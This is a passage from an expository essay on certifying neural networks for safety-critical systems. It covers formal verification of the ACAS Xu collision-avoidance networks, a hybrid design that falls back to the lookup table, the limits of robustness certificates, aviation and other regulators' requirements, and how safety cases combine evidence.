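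These calculations assume that testers wait for faults to appear in random or normal use. A verifier searches for faults directly and can find one that random tests would almost never hit. The train-verify-train loop can therefore avoid much of this slowdown if someone has written a specification and the verifier finishes.

### Rules that nobody has written down

A certificate covers only the rules that people managed to write. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes how much work writing them takes, even for industrial equipment whose inputs are physical measurements. A safety engineer first identifies a hazard through a risk analysis. A control engineer turns it into a concrete limit, such as keeping a temperature below 60°C. A specialist in formal methods then writes the limit in a form that a verifier accepts. The three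 use different technical languages, misunderstandings are common, and the team often has to repeat the process several times.

Formalising a requirement can also change what a counterexample means. At CERN, engineers wanted to know whether a network controlling a cooling tower could ever produce a fan speed in a certain range. They expressed this as the opposite rule, that the speed never falls in that range. A counterexample is then a good result, because it is an input for which the fan reaches the desired speed.

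For perception, nobody can write even the basic terms of the rule, such as "pedestrian", as a formula. Developers can instead verify local robustness around labelled pictures, but this leaves out every pedestrian who looks unlike the ones in those pictures. A network might have a certificate for all the rules its developers could formalise and still miss a person in an unusual costume.

Littlewood and Strigini raised a broader version of this problem in 1993. They expected better tools to reduce errors in proofs, but a proof would still apply to a formal description of the product and its environment, which might not match the real ones. Bridge engineers can allow for such mismatches by making the structure stronger than the calculations require. Software has no obvious equivalent. The nearest is a margin in a neural network's scores, but it only helps against errors that shift the scores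 slightly.

### Correct advisories and colliding aircraft

Fink and colleagues distinguish static properties, which relate one input to one output, from feedback-loop properties, which concern how the system changes over time. Most tools prove feedback-loop properties only for a limited number of steps.

All ten ACAS Xu properties are static, so they don't rule out a collision. Bak and Tran asked whether two aircraft could collide if one of them followed the networks' advice. They divided the possible states into small cells and worked backwards from the collisions to find which earlier states could lead to them. When this failed to prove safety, they used smaller cells, until they found collisions that also occurred in the original system without cells.

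In one recorded run, an intruder approaches from behind. The networks keep advising a weak right turn while the distance falls from 4,208 feet to 2,306, then switch to a strong right turn. Two seconds later, the aircraft are 1,787 feet apart and closing at more than 270 feet per second, with five seconds left before they lose vertical separation.

Bak and Tran made assumptions that favoured the networks, including perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly and an intruder that flies straight. The collisions their backward search found are therefore strong evidence against this early prototype. They show that such failures are possible, but not how often they would occur in practice. Julian and colleagues used simulations to estimate how often the system failed in typical traffic, and the networks did slightly better than the table.

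### Certificates against attackers

Local robustness certificates can also give a false sense of security. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. They point out that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" may lead users to expect more than a scheme provides.

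A certificate can be valid even when the classifier's answer is wrong. Suppose a classifier switches from class 0 to class 1 at x = 0.5, and an attacker moves an input from 0.55 to 0.35. A verifier can validly certify that the output stays class 0 for any further change of up to 0.1, but the correct answer is class 1, which the classifier gave before the attack.

The distance used to measure changes to an input may also have little to do with what attackers can do. A certificate for tiny changes to every pixel does not cover a sticker on a traffic sign, which changes a few pixels a great deal. A developer who wants to claim security has to justify the set of permitted changes, which a verifier can't do.

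### Keeping the original table as a fallback

If a trusted but slower or larger system already exists, a developer can keep part of it. A hybrid version of ACAS Xu uses neural networks where they provably agree with the original table of scores, and uses the table elsewhere. Its designers regard the table as the specification because aviation authorities have already recognised it through the standard for ACAS Xu. They build the system in five steps:

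1. Train networks to reproduce the table. The table already contains every case of interest, so the designers train on all of it and encourage overfitting, which developers normally try to avoid.
2. Divide the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring entries in the table.
3. For each box, use a verifier to find every advisory the network could give anywhere inside. The box passes if the table could also give each of these advisories in that box.
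4. Store the boxes that fail, along with the part of the table that covers them.
5. In flight, check whether the current situation lies in a stored box. If it does, use the table, and otherwise use the network.

The designers tested this for aircraft at fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second, which left 304,000 boxes to check. A fast approximate verifier checked them in about 15 minutes. Two complete verifiers then took 48 to 63 hours, depending on the network, to check the boxes that the first could not prove. The list of failed boxes took up 974 kB for the original network design and about 4 kB for two newly trained designs.

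The developer no longer has to retrain after a violation, because the table handles the box where it occurred. A developer could treat a timeout the same way, but would have to store more of the table. Retraining becomes a way to save memory, and the developer can stop the train-verify-train loop after any round.

The guarantee is weaker than complete agreement with the table. In 87% of the boxes, the table has only one possible advisory, so a network that passes must give that one. In the rest, the table's advisories differ within the box, and the network may give any of them at any point. The proofs also cover only the two chosen speeds, which the designers say are the worst case most of the time. If the table gives bad advice somewhere, the hybrid system will usually give it too.

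The designers criticise earlier verification work on ACAS Xu, including the ten properties of Katz and colleagues, which they believe are not enough for certification because they have no explicit link to the official standard for collision avoidance. Comparing the network with the whole table is a much stronger check, but it requires a reference table, and none exists for recognising pedestrians.

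### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation standards assign each function a design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. For conventional software, engineers trace the code back to written requirements and run tests that exercise every part of it. Neither method suits neural networks. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement, and that one test case can exercise every neuron, so full coverage doesn't show that the network has been tested thoroughly.

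The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with what it calls learning assurance. This is a set of planned activities intended to show that a team has found and corrected errors in the learning process. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's guidance, applicants have to:

- document the data and show that it represents the conditions of use
- measure performance on independent data
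- give numerical bounds on how well the model generalises
- show that the model is robust to small disturbances and unusual conditions
- show that moving the model to the aircraft's computer does not degrade its behaviour

Unlike a certificate, a generalisation bound limits only the average number of errors. With 10,000 independent test inputs, for example, a standard inequality gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one.

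EASA is exploring formal methods as an acceptable way to meet some objectives, though it does not require formal proof. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, run jointly by EASA and Collins Aerospace, applied these methods to a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last, and reports that they can help to assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The network outputs a number for ground maintenance, so the example is much less demanding than collision avoidance.

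If developers cannot fully explain how a model works, EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk. It will also initially reject machine-learning components at levels A and B, where failures have the most severe consequences. This restriction is consistent with the limits of statistical testing, which can support moderate reliability claims but not a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

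EASA's rules are still changing. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that in September 2026 the agency was still moving towards such requirements. Its June 2026 draft of technical guidance also covers reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present, and the agency took comments on the draft until August (EASA, 2026).

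In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) lists questions that regulators can ask applicants, including whether the evidence covers abnormal and rare conditions and how the operator will detect changes in the data after deployment. EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people can trust a system too much or too little.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual projects. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The function is level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins described the network, the conditions of use, the training data and the training process, and supplied test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, present this as evidence that existing procedures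 can accommodate neural networks, but it is evidence only for functions whose failure has minor consequences.

A joint international committee is writing a common standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The first version will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. It sets out processes for managing data, designing and verifying the model, and integrating it with other systems. In August 2025, the committee's two parent bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), were aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and still describes the document as a draft.

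The FAA is concerned that the draft concentrates on the development process rather than on the finished model. It expects applicants to provide evidence about the deployed system, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes. A certificate is evidence of this kind, because a verifier examines the final weights, whatever process produced them. A proven limit on how fast the scores can change would be direct evidence about the system's sensitivity.

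### Cars, industry, medical devices and the EU AI Act

Standards for other industries encourage proof more strongly. Fink and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800, a recent specification on AI safety in road vehicles, recommends formal methods for high-risk systems, as do two more general AI documents, ISO/IEC 24029 and ISO/IEC 5469. Because these are only recommendations, developers can justify another approach, and many will need to for perception systems.

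Other standards barely address the question. IEC 61511, which covers safety systems in the process industry, does not consider neural networks. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level. But *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that another part of the standard acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

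The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure designed for retraining. A medical device manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application. The plan lists the intended changes, describes how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The plan must include criteria that the retrained model has to meet, but these can be ordinary performance tests, and the FDA does not ask for a formal proof.

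Such a plan could include a train-verify-train loop and require each new version to have a certificate before release. If the loop did not end, the manufacturer would keep the old version in use. That is safer than releasing an uncertified replacement only if the old version is acceptable.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, so a fallback like the ACAS Xu table fits its approach well. The Act does not require a certificate, and what counts as "appropriate" depends largely on technical standards.

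The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The original dates for high-risk systems were August 2026 for most uses and August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 move these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. For aircraft, the requirements take effect mainly through aviation law, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the Act's section on high-risk systems.

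### How a safety case combines the evidence

None of these forms of evidence is sufficient on its own for a critical classifier, so developers combine them in a safety case, or assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a main claim into smaller claims, supports each with evidence, and states the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. It can also include defeaters, which are circumstances in which the claim would be false.

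The designers of the hybrid ACAS Xu wrote such a case with 120 elements. One claim is that they have identified and dealt with every situation in which the network is not robust. The evidence is the verifier's result for each box, and the reasoning is that the table replaces the network in every box that fails. A defeater for another part of the argument is that matching an approved table may not show that the system meets its requirements. The designers answer it with simulations that compare the new system with the original in many encounters. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* turns such arguments into reusable patterns based on the committee's work on ED-324.

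Writing the argument down makes gaps easier to find. For example, the developer of a car that uses an uncertified image classifier might claim that the car will brake for pedestrians, and support the claim with test results, a second sensor and monitoring during use. A reviewer can ask whether the camera and the second sensor fail in the same weather. If they do, the two together are much less reliable than their separate test results suggest.

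Littlewood and Strigini warn against assuming that separate components fail independently. In experiments with several teams writing the same program, combining the versions improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply. The teams made similar mistakes, and some inputs were difficult for all of them. Mao and colleagues found that different neural networks also failed to get certificates for many of the same images.

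### Whether the combination is enough

Littlewood and Strigini doubt that combining evidence can justify claims of extremely high reliability. They give a formula for a development method that has succeeded in all n of its past projects. An observer with no prior opinion should put its chance of succeeding again at

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

Ten successes out of ten therefore give a probability of 11/12, or 91.7%. Suppose a failed project produces a system that breaks down once in 10,000 hours on average. If the new system then runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, the probability that it meets its target rises only to 92.4%. A bad system would have survived that test about 90% of the time, so passing it is weak evidence. After 10,000 failure-free hours the probability is 96.8%, which is still far too low for a system whose failure would be catastrophic.

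A formal proof can contribute more because, if valid, it rules out a whole class of failures. Suppose a developer is 99.9% sure that the verifier is correct, that the specification is right and that the deployed network is the one that was verified. That leaves a 0.1% chance that the certificate can't be relied on. Littlewood and Strigini accept this kind of calculation in principle but think the probabilities would be very hard to estimate. They add that if a proof is wrong, the true failure rate could be anything from very low to very high.

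Society already relies on complex software without such proofs, as defenders of current practice can point out. Aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours formally excludes software faults, so authorities judge software mainly by how engineers developed it. Littlewood and Strigini consider this exemption unreasonable when the rest of the safety analysis uses numbers. They acknowledge that some complex products have been extremely reliable. Bell telephone switches in the United States, for example, reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime per year until a large outage in January 1990. But the evidence for this reliability came from years of operating many copies, so engineers did not have it when they first turned the switches on.

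Regulators hope to gain similar experience with neural networks by starting with functions whose failure would do little harm. The FAA plans to move from simple advisory tools to more critical functions as its confidence grows. This is sensible, but each step relies on the new system resembling the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini noted that nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. Similarity is at least as hard to measure for neural networks, since two with the same design and nearly the same accuracy can fail on different inputs. A regulator could therefore learn something from years of safe altitude recommendations about how well Collins Aerospace develops neural networks, but very little about whether another network will turn an aircraft the right way.
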